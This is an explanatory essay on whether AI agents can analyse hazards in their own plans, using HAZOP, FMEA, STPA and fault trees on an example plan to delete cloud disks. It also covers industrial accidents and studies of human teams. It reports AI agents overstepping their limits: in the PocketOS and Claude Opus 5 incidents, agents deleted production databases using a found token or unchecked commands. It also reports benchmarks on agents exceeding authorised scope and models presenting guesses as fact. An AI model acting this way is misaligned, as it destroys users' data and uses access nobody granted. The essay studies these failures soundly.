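# Can AI agents reliably run hazard analysis on their own plans?

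## Hazard analysis, and what it means for an agent to analyse its own plan

Hazard analysis is a structured search, before acting, for ways a system or plan could cause harm and for measures that would prevent it. Engineers use it on chemical plants and spacecraft, and hospital staff use it on routines such as dispensing drugs. Analysts start from a description of what should happen and produce a list of things that could go wrong, usually with causes, consequences and a remedy for each.

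A developer can instruct an AI agent to do the same with its own plan. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools to run commands, edit files or send messages. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Because the agent can act, a mistake in its plan can destroy files or affect people. Whether anyone can rely on the agent's own analysis to prevent this depends partly on what hazard analysis requires.

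### Hazards, losses and a plan to delete some disks

A loss is an outcome that the people affected want to avoid, such as injury, destroyed data or leaked secrets. A hazard is a state or event that can lead to a loss under bad conditions. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) illustrate the difference with a nuclear power plant. A release of radioactive material is a hazard. Whether it kills anyone also depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest city, which the plant's engineers cannot control. They can control the release, so they design their safeguards around it. A safeguard is any measure that prevents a hazard or limits the loss it causes.

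Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its cloud storage bill. The agent proposes three steps:

1. List all the disk volumes in the company's account.
2. Select those that have been unattached for 30 days.
3. Delete them, together with their snapshots.

A volume is a virtual disk that the company rents and attaches to one of its rented machines. A snapshot is a backup of the volume at one moment. The plan makes sense because AWS, Amazon's cloud business, keeps charging for storage after a customer detaches a volume, until the customer deletes it (*Detach an Amazon EBS volume from an Amazon EC2 instance*). But the data also stays on the volume, and the customer can later attach it to a different machine (*Amazon EBS volume lifecycle*). Because an unattached volume may still be needed, AWS advises customers to check their compliance duties and back up important data before deleting one.

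Suppose the finance team keeps accounts on one volume, which it attaches once a quarter. The hazard is deleting a volume that someone still needs. If no other copy of the accounts exists, this leads to a loss, the destruction of the accounts. Asking the finance team first would prevent the hazard. Keeping the snapshots would limit the loss, since a snapshot can be used to restore a volume, but step 3 deletes them too.

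### HAZOP: departures from the intention

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team looks for ways each part of a process could depart from what its designers intended. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) describe the usual procedure for a chemical plant. The team needs a full description of the process, almost always with a piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows the plant's pipes, vessels, valves and instruments. The team works through the plant one section, or "node", at a time. The designer explains what the section should do, and the chair then leads the team through a list of guidewords. Combining a guideword with a property of the process gives a deviation, such as "no flow" from "no" and "flow". For each credible deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, and whether the existing safeguards are enough. If they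 are not, the team records in the minutes an action and who is responsible for it.

The department's sample study covers an imaginary refinery that recovers kerosene. For "high flow" in the feed line, the team lists a faulty flow controller as the cause and a flooded distillation column that stops operating as the consequence. It finds no existing safeguard, recommends an independent high-flow alarm, and assigns the job to the instrument engineer.

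According to the process-safety firm Primatech, a node can also be a step in a procedure, so the method can be used on a plan. One of its examples is the maintenance step "replace check valve" (a check valve lets fluid through in only one direction). Applying the guideword "reverse" to this step gives a valve installed backwards. The seven standard guidewords apply to the storage plan as follows.

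| Guideword | Meaning | A deviation in the storage plan |
|---|---|---|
| No | None of the intention happens | The agent deletes nothing and the charges continue |
| More | Quantitative increase | The agent deletes volumes in every region, though the request covered one |
| Less | Quantitative decrease | The agent reads only the first page of the list and misses most idle volumes |
| As well as | The intention happens, together with something else | The agent selects the idle volumes and also the quarterly accounts |
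| Part of | Only some of the intention happens | The agent deletes the snapshots but fails to delete the volumes |
| Reverse | The opposite of the intention happens | The agent selects the attached volumes and spares the idle ones |
| Other than | Something quite different happens | The agent works in the wrong account |

Some of these need little further thought. The alarming-looking "Reverse" already has a safeguard. AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS volume* explains that a customer cannot delete a volume while it is attached to a machine. But "As well as" deserves a full row in the worksheet.

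| Node | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2: select volumes | As well as: the selection includes a volume still in use | The rule tests attachment, and the finance team attaches its volume once a quarter | Step 3 destroys the accounts and their backups | None in the plan | Ask each volume's owner before step 3; keep the snapshots for six months |

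### FMEA: ways for each step to fail

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through the components of a system or the steps of a process and works out how each one can fail. Unlike a HAZOP team, which has to find a believable cause for a deviation, an FMEA team can assume the failure and work out its effects on the rest of the system. The New South Wales Department of Planning rates FMEA as good at finding single failures that contribute to accidents and poor at finding combinations of them.

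The hospital version in the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *QI Essentials Toolkit* (2017) begins with a team that includes everyone involved in the process, down to the couriers who carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. The team agrees on an ordered list of steps. For each step it writes down the failure modes (what could go wrong), their causes and their effects, and then gives each failure mode three ratings from 1 to 10. Multiplied together, they make the risk priority number:

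RPN = severity × occurrence × detectability

The detectability scale is reversed, so a 10 means the failure would most probably escape notice. The RPN is the product of the three scores and lies between 1 and 1,000. In the institute's example, nurses bypassing the proper procedure for taking drugs from a storage device is rated 8 for severity, 7 for occurrence and 5 for detectability, which gives an RPN of 280. Giving a first dose before a pharmacist has reviewed the order has an RPN of only 30, because the team rated its severity at 1. Teams start with the failure modes that have the highest RPNs. They can also recalculate the RPN for a proposed remedy, and sometimes find that an attractive idea would raise it. The RPN has known flaws as a way of ranking risks, but it makes the analysts' judgements explicit.

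Here is a row for the storage plan, with invented ratings.

| Step | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | RPN | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3: delete volumes and snapshots | The agent deletes the only copy of the accounts | The selection rule ignores who owns a volume and what it holds | The finance team cannot close the quarter | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 | Keep the snapshots for six months |

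Detectability gets an 8 because nobody would look for the volume until the quarter ended. With the snapshots still there, severity might fall to 3 and the RPN to 72. The 3 for occurrence is the least certain score in the row, because the agent has only what it can look up in the account and what it learned in training. A hospital team can ask people who have watched the process for years how often something goes wrong.

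### STPA: commands that are unsafe in context

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, addresses accidents in which every part worked as designed. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs registered a landing. The sensors also normally produced false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had written this into the software requirements, and the engines stopped 40 metres above the surface. An analyst who asked how each component might break would have had little reason to find this problem.

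The analysis has four steps. The analyst first agrees with the people affected on the losses to prevent, names the hazards that lead to them, and inverts each hazard into a constraint, such as "the agent must not delete a volume that someone still needs". Next comes a model of the control structure: who or what issues commands, to which process, and what feedback comes back. In the third step the analyst takes each command and looks for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that lead to a hazard in some particular context. There are four kinds:

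- the controller does not give the command, and its absence leads to a hazard
- the controller gives the command, and this leads to a hazard
- the command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- the command stops too soon or lasts too long, which applies only to continuous commands such as braking

In the fourth step, the analyst works out why a controller might do any of these things, and why a process might fail to follow a safe command. The answers become requirements, design changes and tests.

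Context carries most of the weight. Braking is what an aircraft's automatic brakes are for, and it becomes unsafe "during a normal takeoff", in Leveson and Thomas's example. Deleting a volume is just as ordinary. For the command "delete volume and snapshots", the row reads:

| Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves abandoned volumes in place, and the company keeps paying for them | The agent deletes a volume that the finance team still needs for its quarterly accounts | The agent deletes a volume before its owner has had time to answer | Not applicable: deletion is a single command |

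In the fourth step, the analyst would ask why the agent might give the command in the second cell. Leveson and Thomas use the term "process model" for a controller's picture of what it controls. Here the agent receives the feedback "unattached for 30 days" and infers "nobody needs this", which becomes part of its process model. The lander's software made the same kind of inference from a leg sensor.

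*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a language-model agent that writes code and runs experiments inside an AI company. In the control structure, the agent is one of several controllers, alongside monitoring models and human auditors. One hazard is that the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. A human analyst examines the agent from outside in that study, whereas an agent that runs STPA on its own plan has to include itself in the control structure.

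### Fault tree analysis: backwards from the loss

To build a fault tree, an analyst names one undesired result, the top event, and works backwards through everything that could realistically cause it. Branches meet at OR gates, which need any one of their inputs to occur, or at AND gates, which need all of them. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) explains how to extract the tree's minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. A cut set with one member is a single failure that is enough to cause the top event. Where probabilities are available for the basic events, analysts calculate one for each cut set and usually add these up to estimate the probability of the top event.

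For the storage plan, the top event is the permanent loss of the accounts. It occurs only if both the volume and the snapshots are lost, so these two events feed an AND gate. Step 3 deletes both based on the selection made in step 2, so a single wrong selection causes both losses, and the minimal cut set has one member. If the plan kept the snapshots, the top event would require both a wrong selection and an unusable snapshot. Suppose a wrong selection has a 2 per cent chance and an unusable snapshot a 5 per cent chance, the two are independent, and there is no other copy of the data. Keeping the snapshots would then reduce the chance of losing the accounts from one in fifty to one in a thousand (0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001).

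NASA cautions that a fault tree never lists every cause, because it contains only the faults its analyst considers realistic. The other three methods have much the same limit, since a guideword or an empty column prompts a question that the analyst must still know enough to answer.

### When the author of the plan is the analyst

In a plant study, that knowledge comes from a team of people and from written documents. The New South Wales Department of Planning expects a HAZOP team of about five to eight people, including engineers from several disciplines, the future operations manager and a chair who is independent of the operator. Primatech allows about two hours for a simple node and four to six, or more, for a complex one. In the US, the federal regulation *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR) requires employers whose plants handle large quantities of dangerous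 chemicals to compile written information before the analysis starts, including the process chemistry, safe operating limits and piping diagrams. It also requires the team to include someone with experience of that process and someone who knows the analysis method.

The storage plan might run from request to last deletion in a few minutes. Often no drawing shows which department relies on which disk, so the agent writes its own description from command output and the wording of the request. There is often no team either, so the agent that wrote the plan also names the hazards, rates them and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. HAZOP practice treats the designer as an essential source of information but adds people who can disagree. Primatech suggests including a devil's advocate and a senior engineer who has never worked on the process, because a team made up only of people who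 know it well is prone to groupthink. A developer can tell an agent to play those roles in turn, but the same model would still produce every opinion.

There are reasons to try it anyway. HAZOP meetings become tedious, so the New South Wales guidelines recommend sessions of no more than half a day, but a model can apply seven guidewords to three steps in moments. Most small plans would otherwise get no analysis. Mylius also expects a systematic method to increase the share of the work that language models could do instead of human experts.

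Two human practices come closer to the agent's situation than a full plant study does. One is job hazard analysis, described in *Job Hazard Analysis* (2002) from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. The analyst breaks a job into steps and asks, for each one, what can go wrong, what the consequences would be, how it could happen, what else contributes and how likely it is. For example, a worker who clears a snag beside a moving pulley could catch a hand and lose fingers, and this is likely because the pulley has no guard. OSHA encourages employees to analyse their own jobs because they know them best. It still wants them to report what they find to the employer, and it has a supervisor watch the job and review the list of steps with the worker.

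The other is the review of proposed changes to a plant. Before any change other than a like-for-like replacement, the procedures the eCFR requires must cover the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, the operating procedures it alters, the time it needs and the authorisation it requires. These items fit the storage plan fairly well. The technical basis is that idle disks cost money. The plan alters the finance team's quarterly routine, which nobody mentioned to the agent. It also needs authorisation, which an agent working alone cannot give itself.

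### Four tests of "reliably"

An agent's analysis can look thorough and still leave the accounts unprotected. It can fail at different points, so judging whether it is reliable takes four tests. The first is whether its premises are true. If the agent believes that any unattached volume is unused, every row it writes afterwards will be based on that error, however carefully it applies the guidewords.

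If the premises are true, the next test is whether the agent finds the hazards. Human teams with drawings and experienced chairs miss some, so we shouldn't expect an agent to find them all. A long list of hazards doesn't by itself show that the analysis is good. An agent that flagged every volume as possibly needed would flag the accounts, but it would save no money, and people would soon stop reading its warnings.

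Another test is whether anyone catches the errors in the analysis. The agent, a different model or a person may review the worksheet, and a good review can correct a false premise or fill in a missing row. The last test is whether the plan changes as a result. The US process safety rule separately requires employers to resolve the team's recommendations promptly and document how they did so. Even a correct analysis doesn't prevent harm if the agent writes "step 3 may destroy the only copy" and then carries out step 3 anyway.

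A little arithmetic shows how the tests combine. For a given hazard, let *p* be the chance that the relevant premises are true, *h* the chance that the agent then finds the hazard, *c* the chance that a check repairs an analysis that has missed it, and *a* the chance that the agent changes the plan once the hazard is on the list. The chance that the plan ends up safer is

*a* × [*ph* + (1 − *ph*) × *c*]

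If *p*, *h* and *a* are each 0.9 and *c* is 0.5, the result is about 0.81. Perfect checking would raise it only to 0.9, because the agent would still ignore one known hazard in ten.

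## Describing the plan: errors the analysis inherits

Every method of hazard analysis starts from a description of the system or plan being analysed. An agent that analyses its own plan writes this description itself, using the same beliefs it used to make the plan. If one of those beliefs is false, the error is already in the analysis when the agent starts looking for hazards.

### One false premise in the storage plan

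The worksheets for the storage plan had a row about the finance team's accounts because the analyst knew how that team worked. Suppose instead that the agent believes unattached volumes are unused. When it describes step 2 and its 30-day rule for the analysis, it writes the intention as "select the unused volumes", which makes its inference look like part of the design.

It then applies the guideword "as well as" and gets a sensible deviation, that the selection includes a volume in use. But for this agent "in use" means "attached", so the only cause it can think of is that someone attaches a volume after it has made the list. The row comes out like this:

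| Node | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2: select unused volumes | As well as: the selection includes a volume in use | Someone attaches a volume after the agent has made the list | Step 3 tries to delete a volume in use | AWS refuses to delete an attached volume | None |

Given the premise, nothing in the row is wrong. No row concerns ownership, because an unused disk has no owner worth asking.

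Switching methods doesn't help. In an FMEA, the agent would still rate the loss of the accounts 9 for severity, but it might rate occurrence 1 and detectability 2, since a refused deletion produces an error message. Those ratings would lower the RPN from 216 to 18. In STPA, the agent would write the constraint "must not delete a volume that someone still needs" and conclude that the 30-day rule satisfies it.

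Later steps can make the belief look better supported than it is. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of how agents fail at long tasks, describes agents that commit early to an unstated assumption, reuse it over many steps and treat intermediate results as confirmation. Here, step 1 might return forty unattached volumes, which the agent would then report as unused.

The formula for the chance that a plan ends up safer needs a correction for this. It gave a check the same chance, *c*, of repairing any missed hazard. A check that relies on the same premises will rarely repair a miss that a false premise caused. If it never does, the formula becomes

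*a* × [*ph* + *p*(1 − *h*) × *c*]

With *p*, *h* and *a* at 0.9 and *c* at 0.5, the result drops from 0.81 to 0.77. If the agent found every hazard that its premises allow, the result would return only to 0.81, which is *a* × *p*.

A language model has read a great deal about storage and may well know that people sometimes keep idle disks for a reason. It could write "I am assuming that nobody needs these volumes" and treat this as a hazard, which is a fair objection to this argument. An agent that does so has done about as well as it can without asking anyone, but it still has to ask the finance team whether they need the volumes.

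### The cool flange at Equilon

People who judge the safety of their own plans can make the same mistake. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Management of Change* (2001) describes a fire at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, in November 1998. The fire started in a delayed coking unit, which turns heavy, tar-like oil into lighter products and solid coke, which collects in drums several storeys high. Operators normally cool a full drum with steam and then water before they open it.

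A storm cut the power when one drum had been filling for about an hour and was roughly 7 per cent full. Power returned after two hours, but steam took another ten. By then the oil in the pipe to the drum had begun to solidify, and the operators could not inject steam by the normal route.

No written procedure covered a partly filled drum. In 1996 operators cooled one with water, and a torrent of water, oil and coke poured out when they opened it. An internal team recommended writing a procedure, but nobody finished one. The supervisor knew about the 1996 incident, so he told the night shift to add no water and let the drum stand.

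The next morning he met the operators to work out how to empty the drum. No engineers attended. The exposed part of the flange at the bottom of the drum felt cool, and sensors on the drum's outer surface showed about 230°F (110°C), compared with 800°F (about 430°C) for a typical full drum. They decided that the contents were not very hot and that they could open the drum safely after injecting some steam.

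These people considered hazards. They rejected a suggestion to add 100 barrels of water, kept the number of workers nearby to a minimum, and made those removing the bolts wear breathing apparatus in case toxic compounds remained. These safeguards would have been reasonable if the drum had held only lukewarm tar, but only the material next to the walls had cooled. In the core, residual heat was still breaking down the oil and building up a pocket of hot, pressurised vapour. When the operator lowered the bottom cover, about 37 hours after the power failed, the vapour escaped and caught fire, killing the supervisor, an operator and four contract workers.

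The flange and the sensors both indicated the temperature near the outside of the drum, although they seemed to be independent checks. A reviewer could have asked what the readings would be if the core were still hot, and found that they would look much the same. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a hazard analysis would probably have established the limits of the temperature readings and identified the possible release of a large volume of very hot liquid. Heat-transfer calculations would have shown that the drum needed weeks to cool. The board wanted a team with experience of operations, safety procedures and engineering calculations to manage such a change, and it noted that no emergency had required haste.

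People with engineering knowledge can still be misled by a bad reading. The same bulletin covers an explosion six weeks earlier at the CONDEA Vista detergent plant in Baltimore. A chemist and an engineer tested the sludge blocking a reactor, did some energy calculations and recommended dissolving it with water. They went home once the temperature reading had stabilised, but the sensor was in a stagnant pipe and did not show the process temperature. The night shift then misunderstood a one-line instruction and injected steam continuously. The reactor exploded and injured four people.

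### PocketOS, April 2026

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is Jer Crane's account of an incident at PocketOS, the company he founded, which makes booking software for car rental firms. He wrote it about 30 hours after the incident. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. In an unrelated file it found an API token, a password that programs use, which Crane had created for managing web domains. The token also allowed deletions, and a single call removed the production database, which customers were using.

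When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. It had not checked whether other environments shared the volume, and it had not read Railway's documentation. It added that nobody had asked it to delete anything and that its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them.

This is weaker evidence than the word "confessed" implies, because a model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible account that may not match what produced the command. The evidence for what the model did is stronger. Abdelwahab, who gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane about the token, the call and the lack of any instruction to delete. They differ over the backups. Crane, believing they had been deleted with the volume, restored a three-month-old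 copy. Abdelwahab explains that the call only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway later recovered all the data. Both writers had reputations to protect, but Abdelwahab wrote later, when the outcome was known.

The agent could have looked up which environments used the volume, read the API documentation for the command, or asked Crane. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about another customer's deletion eleven days earlier, a Railway employee quotes the documentation as warning that the call "will permanently delete the volume and all its data". The 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions through Railway's dashboard, though Railway has since extended it to the API.

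### Claude Opus 5 and the shadow database, July 2026

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records a similar loss on 28 July. A developer gave Claude Opus 5 access to a personal website's live database and let it repair the database's structure. In a short Reddit post, the developer complained that the agent had wiped everything within ten minutes. The fullest account, Antipov's (2026) *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), is second-hand.

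The agent was using Prisma, a toolkit for managing databases, and ran a command called `prisma migrate diff`. To plan a change, older versions of Prisma replay all earlier changes in a disposable "shadow" database. Madden (2026), writing for Prisma in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run, without asking. The agent gave the production database's address as the shadow database's, so Prisma emptied all 22 tables and rebuilt the structure from outdated files. Two tables disappeared entirely because those files did not include them.

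According to Antipov, the agent had mistaken the production database for a temporary one. It could also have known that the database was live but thought that a command named "diff" would only compare things. The two errors call for different checks. The agent could have caught the first by comparing the database's address with the one the website used, and the second by reading Prisma's documentation, which warns that using the same address for the main and shadow databases might delete all the data.

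Afterwards the agent told the developer that it had to stop and check for damage, then that the database was destroyed and that it was at fault. Such prompt disclosure is useful, but the tables were already gone. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

### False facts, narrow boundaries and assumed permissions

These cases involve three different faults, and a better worksheet would help with some more than others.

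| Fault | In the storage plan | In an incident | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false fact | An unattached volume is unused | Equilon: a cool flange means a cool drum | A look at the world |
| A boundary drawn too narrowly | The plan covers disks and leaves out the finance team's routine | PocketOS: the agent considered staging and left out production | A worksheet can raise the question; a look at the world answers it |
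| A permission assumed but never given | A request to cut the bill becomes leave to destroy backups | PocketOS: the agent used a token meant for web domains to delete a volume | Often the worksheet alone, by comparison with the request |

A false fact is the hardest of the three to catch on paper. A column headed "How do we know?" would help a little. The agent would have to write "they have been unattached for 30 days" next to "these volumes are unused", and a reader could see that the first doesn't prove the second. But the Equilon group could have filled in that column convincingly with two temperature observations. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) starts from the problem that a model's training doesn't cover a user's particular environment, so it has the agent test ways an action could be wrong before taking it.

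An agent that draws the system boundary too narrowly may be right about everything inside it and still miss hazards outside it. A worksheet can widen the analysis by requiring the agent to list everything else that uses a resource and where its backups are. An agent running STPA on the PocketOS fix would have had to draw the token, the volume and the services that depended on the volume. It might have left the services blank, but the blank would have given it a reason to check, which it could only do by querying Railway or asking someone.

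An agent can be right that a volume is unused and still lack permission to delete it. *NAQD Env* (2026), a benchmark for whether agents withdraw actions when circumstances change, distinguishes evidential premises, which concern whether a fact is warranted, from authorisational ones, which concern whether someone has given permission to act. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its list of reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It classes believing that a shared resource is only for testing as an honest mistake and using a credential the agent happened to find as overeager behaviour, and the PocketOS agent did both.

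A better worksheet looks most promising here, because much of the evidence is already in the conversation. If the PocketOS agent had needed to quote the instruction that authorised each destructive command, it would have found none. It would also have had a rule against proceeding in front of it. The agent could have resolved a blank in that column of the worksheet by asking Crane, without investigating Railway's systems.

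### How often agents misjudge the reach of an action

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how agents behave when a harmless request leaves something out. They built 69 tasks from the everyday work of running software, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service, and wrote 32 versions of each instruction. The versions differed in whether they named the exact target or referred only to "the old one", and in whether the work was on a contained system or on a shared or live one, where a mistake would spread. The agents ran without human confirmation, and a program compared the system before and after to identify what they had changed.

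In runs where the agents acted, they changed the wrong object or did more than necessary 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the time, depending on the agent and model. Because the agents often did not act, this was 27 to 46 per cent of all runs. Vague targets caused most of these errors. Among runs where the agents acted, the share in which they changed the wrong object rose from 9.6 per cent when the target was fully specified to 75.1 per cent when it was most ambiguous.

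Agents were almost as likely to act when the possible damage was more extensive, doing so in 64.0 per cent of runs on shared or live systems and 65.5 per cent on contained ones. They asked more questions when several objects matched the description, but not when more damage was possible. Ji and colleagues suggest that an ambiguous target gives an agent something specific to ask about, whereas a larger possible loss does not point to any missing fact. If so, an agent with the storage plan would be more likely to ask which volumes are meant than who else needs them.

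The experiment is limited evidence about hazard analysis because it recorded the agents' actions but not their beliefs, and nobody told the agents to analyse hazards first. It also used Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, none of which was among the leading models by late 2026.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents stay within the scope a user has authorised. In one of their 500 scenarios, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and the only copy of a set of live passwords. Across about 7,500 runs, agents exceeded the authorised scope in 0.2 to 27.7 per cent of cases. The rate depended heavily on the software around the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 per cent of runs inside Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, and in 1.1 per cent inside OpenHands, which asks before continuing.

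In a smaller test with 76 paired scenarios in Claude Code, Qu and colleagues found that removing an explicit statement of what the user had authorised raised the rate of overstepping by 12 to 17 percentage points for each of three models. This supports writing permissions down, although the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. The effect shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 points for the one model they checked when they also varied other features of the tasks.

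Stronger models do better on some tests of this kind. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the failure rate on a test of destructive actions in production systems fell from 25.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.2 per cent for Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS incident, and 0.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. But unverified premises still occur. In 886 sessions of everyday use of a near-final Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found 41 cases of the model stating an unverified guess as fact, the most common of six recurring failures.

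New models do not always improve on earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. For the next generation, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

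## How much human teams miss with the standard methods

Human teams have used the standard methods for decades, so their record is a reasonable basis for judging how well an agent finds the hazards in its plan. Researchers have checked teams' lists against expert benchmarks, other teams' lists and recorded incidents. In all of these checks, competent people missed many hazards, including some obvious ones. None of the checks gives a true miss rate (the share of real hazards that a reviewer fails to flag), because nobody has a complete list of the real hazards.

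### Method statements on construction sites

Contractors on British construction sites often write a method statement before a job, explaining how they will do the work and what could hurt someone. A method statement is closer to an agent's plan than a refinery HAZOP is, because it covers one job and the people responsible for that job write it.

*Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects* (Carter and Smith, 2006) examined these statements on three projects. It compared the hazards identified in the statements with those that should have been identified, "based upon current knowledge", and scored the result on an index where 1 means that nothing is missing. The highest scores were 0.899 for a nuclear project, 0.728 for a railway project and 0.665 for a project that combined railway work with general construction. At most 6.7 per cent of the statements identified every hazard they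 should have.

Statements can include 90 per cent of hazards on average and still rarely be complete. If each hazard has a 90 per cent chance of being included, independently of the others, a statement for a job with 20 hazards has only a 12 per cent chance of including them all (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). The index may also overstate the contractors' performance, since a hazard that nobody knew about couldn't lower the score.

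### Two hospital teams, two antibiotics

In 2009, Shebl, Franklin and Barber asked two hospital teams in the same English health service trust to run separate FMEAs on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin, to test whether the teams would reach the same answer. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) tabulates the results of this first study.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
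|---|---|---|---|
| Failure modes | about 50 | about 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Sum of all RPNs | 1,165 | 4,518 | not applicable |

Together the teams identified about 83 different failure modes, and each team found roughly 60 per cent of them. They also disagreed about which five mattered most. A hospital that had commissioned only one of these analyses would have had no sign that a second would repeat at most a third of the failure modes in the first.

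A follow-up study, *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), compared the teams' lists with what happened on the wards. One of the researchers shadowed pharmacists for two weeks and drew her own flowchart of the process. It had the same main steps as the teams' charts, so a bad description of the process doesn't explain what the teams left out.

The researchers then searched three years of the trust's incident reports and found 22 that fell within the scope of the analyses. Thirteen (59 per cent) matched a failure that the teams had listed. Of the other nine, two concerned a prescription for the wrong route into the body, and seven concerned doses that patients never received. Neither team had listed omitted doses, although they are one of the most obvious ways for a drug process to fail and the HAZOP guideword "no" leads directly to them.

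The 59 per cent figure is rough because it comes from 22 incidents, and staff report only a small fraction of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which reporting systems picked up about 6 per cent of the adverse events that a review of patient records found. The incidents staff do report may not be typical of the rest. The omitted doses are stronger evidence than the percentage, because they show that a team can miss a failure that its own colleagues keep reporting.

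### Why the risk priority number misleads

The RPN that FMEA teams use to rank failure modes runs from 1 to 1,000, but it isn't a true measurement on that scale. Shebl and colleagues explain why, drawing largely on earlier work by the engineer John Bowles.

Three ratings from 1 to 10 can combine in 1,000 ways, but their product, the RPN, can take only 120 different values. It can never be a multiple of 11, 13 or any larger prime, because no rating has such a factor. The gaps widen towards the top of the scale, where the highest possible values are 1,000, 900, 810 and 800. Lower down, 24 different combinations give an RPN of 60, so a rare catastrophe can get the same score as a frequent nuisance.

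The same change in a rating can also have very different effects. One extra point of severity raises the RPN by occurrence × detectability, whatever those happen to be. Take two failure modes that both score 192:

- 3 × 8 × 8 = 192, and with one more point of severity 4 × 8 × 8 = 256, a rise of 64
- 8 × 3 × 8 = 192, and with one more point of severity 9 × 3 × 8 = 216, a rise of 24

The second calculation ends with the storage plan worksheet's ratings for deleting the only copy of the accounts, which give an RPN of 216. A failure of severity 4 that happens often and is equally hard to notice would score 256 and rank above it. The occurrence rating of 3 was the agent's least certain judgement, and a one-point change matters even more there. Raising it to 4 would lift the deletion's RPN to 288.

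The underlying problem is that the ratings are ordinal. They put outcomes in order, but the distance between an 8 and a 9 has no fixed size, so multiplying the ratings has no clear meaning. Suppose a team changed the severity rating for losing the accounts from 9 to 12 and left the lower ratings alone. The severities would stay in the same order, but the RPN for losing the accounts would become 288, putting it above the failure that scored 256. Because the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of labels, it is a poor guide to what to fix first.

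People also disagree about how to rate failure modes. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a British centre, staff rated 34 failure modes individually. For half of them, the ratings for severity, occurrence or detectability differed by more than five points. The group then met, agreed on scores, removed two failure modes and added four that were missing from the facilitator's list.

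McElroy, Khorzad and colleagues (2016), in *Failure mode and effects analysis*, compared the full calculation with a simplified method and found that the simplified method separated the failures less well. That favors the full calculation, but finer separation is only useful if the failures are ranked in the right order. Shebl and colleagues suggest that teams can discuss potential failures well without turning them into numbers.

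### HAZOP, and the effect of more time

The evidence on HAZOP is older. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, studied how complete a risk analysis procedure was in practice during the construction and operation of a chemical plant. He set a demanding condition for completeness, that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not yet investigated.

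*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) summarises experiments in which Suokas assessed HAZOP on three measures. Reliability was the share that one analyst or team found of all the hazards identified in an experiment. It reached 100 per cent in only one of three studies, and fell to as low as 50 per cent when the count included constant safety pitfalls and events that could lead to accidents. Coverage, the share found of the kinds of hazard that the method is supposed to look for, was 89 per cent. Validity, the share found of the hazards that appeared in accident reports, was 71 per cent. The difference between coverage and validity suggests that some accidents arose from hazards that HAZOP doesn't lead a team to look for. In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

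Caseley and colleagues also studied an unusual case in which two contractors were competing to supply the UK Ministry of Defence with the same piece of vehicle-mounted equipment. Each had to analyse the equipment's hazards under the same safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. An independent safety auditor matched the two lists of hazards halfway through the project phase, and a different auditor did so again at the end.

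To estimate how many hazards both contractors had missed, they borrowed a method that biologists use to count animals. A biologist tags the animals in one catch, releases them, and sees what share of the next catch has tags. With hazards, one list provides the tags and the other provides the second catch:

estimated total = (hazards on list 1 × hazards on list 2) ÷ hazards on both lists

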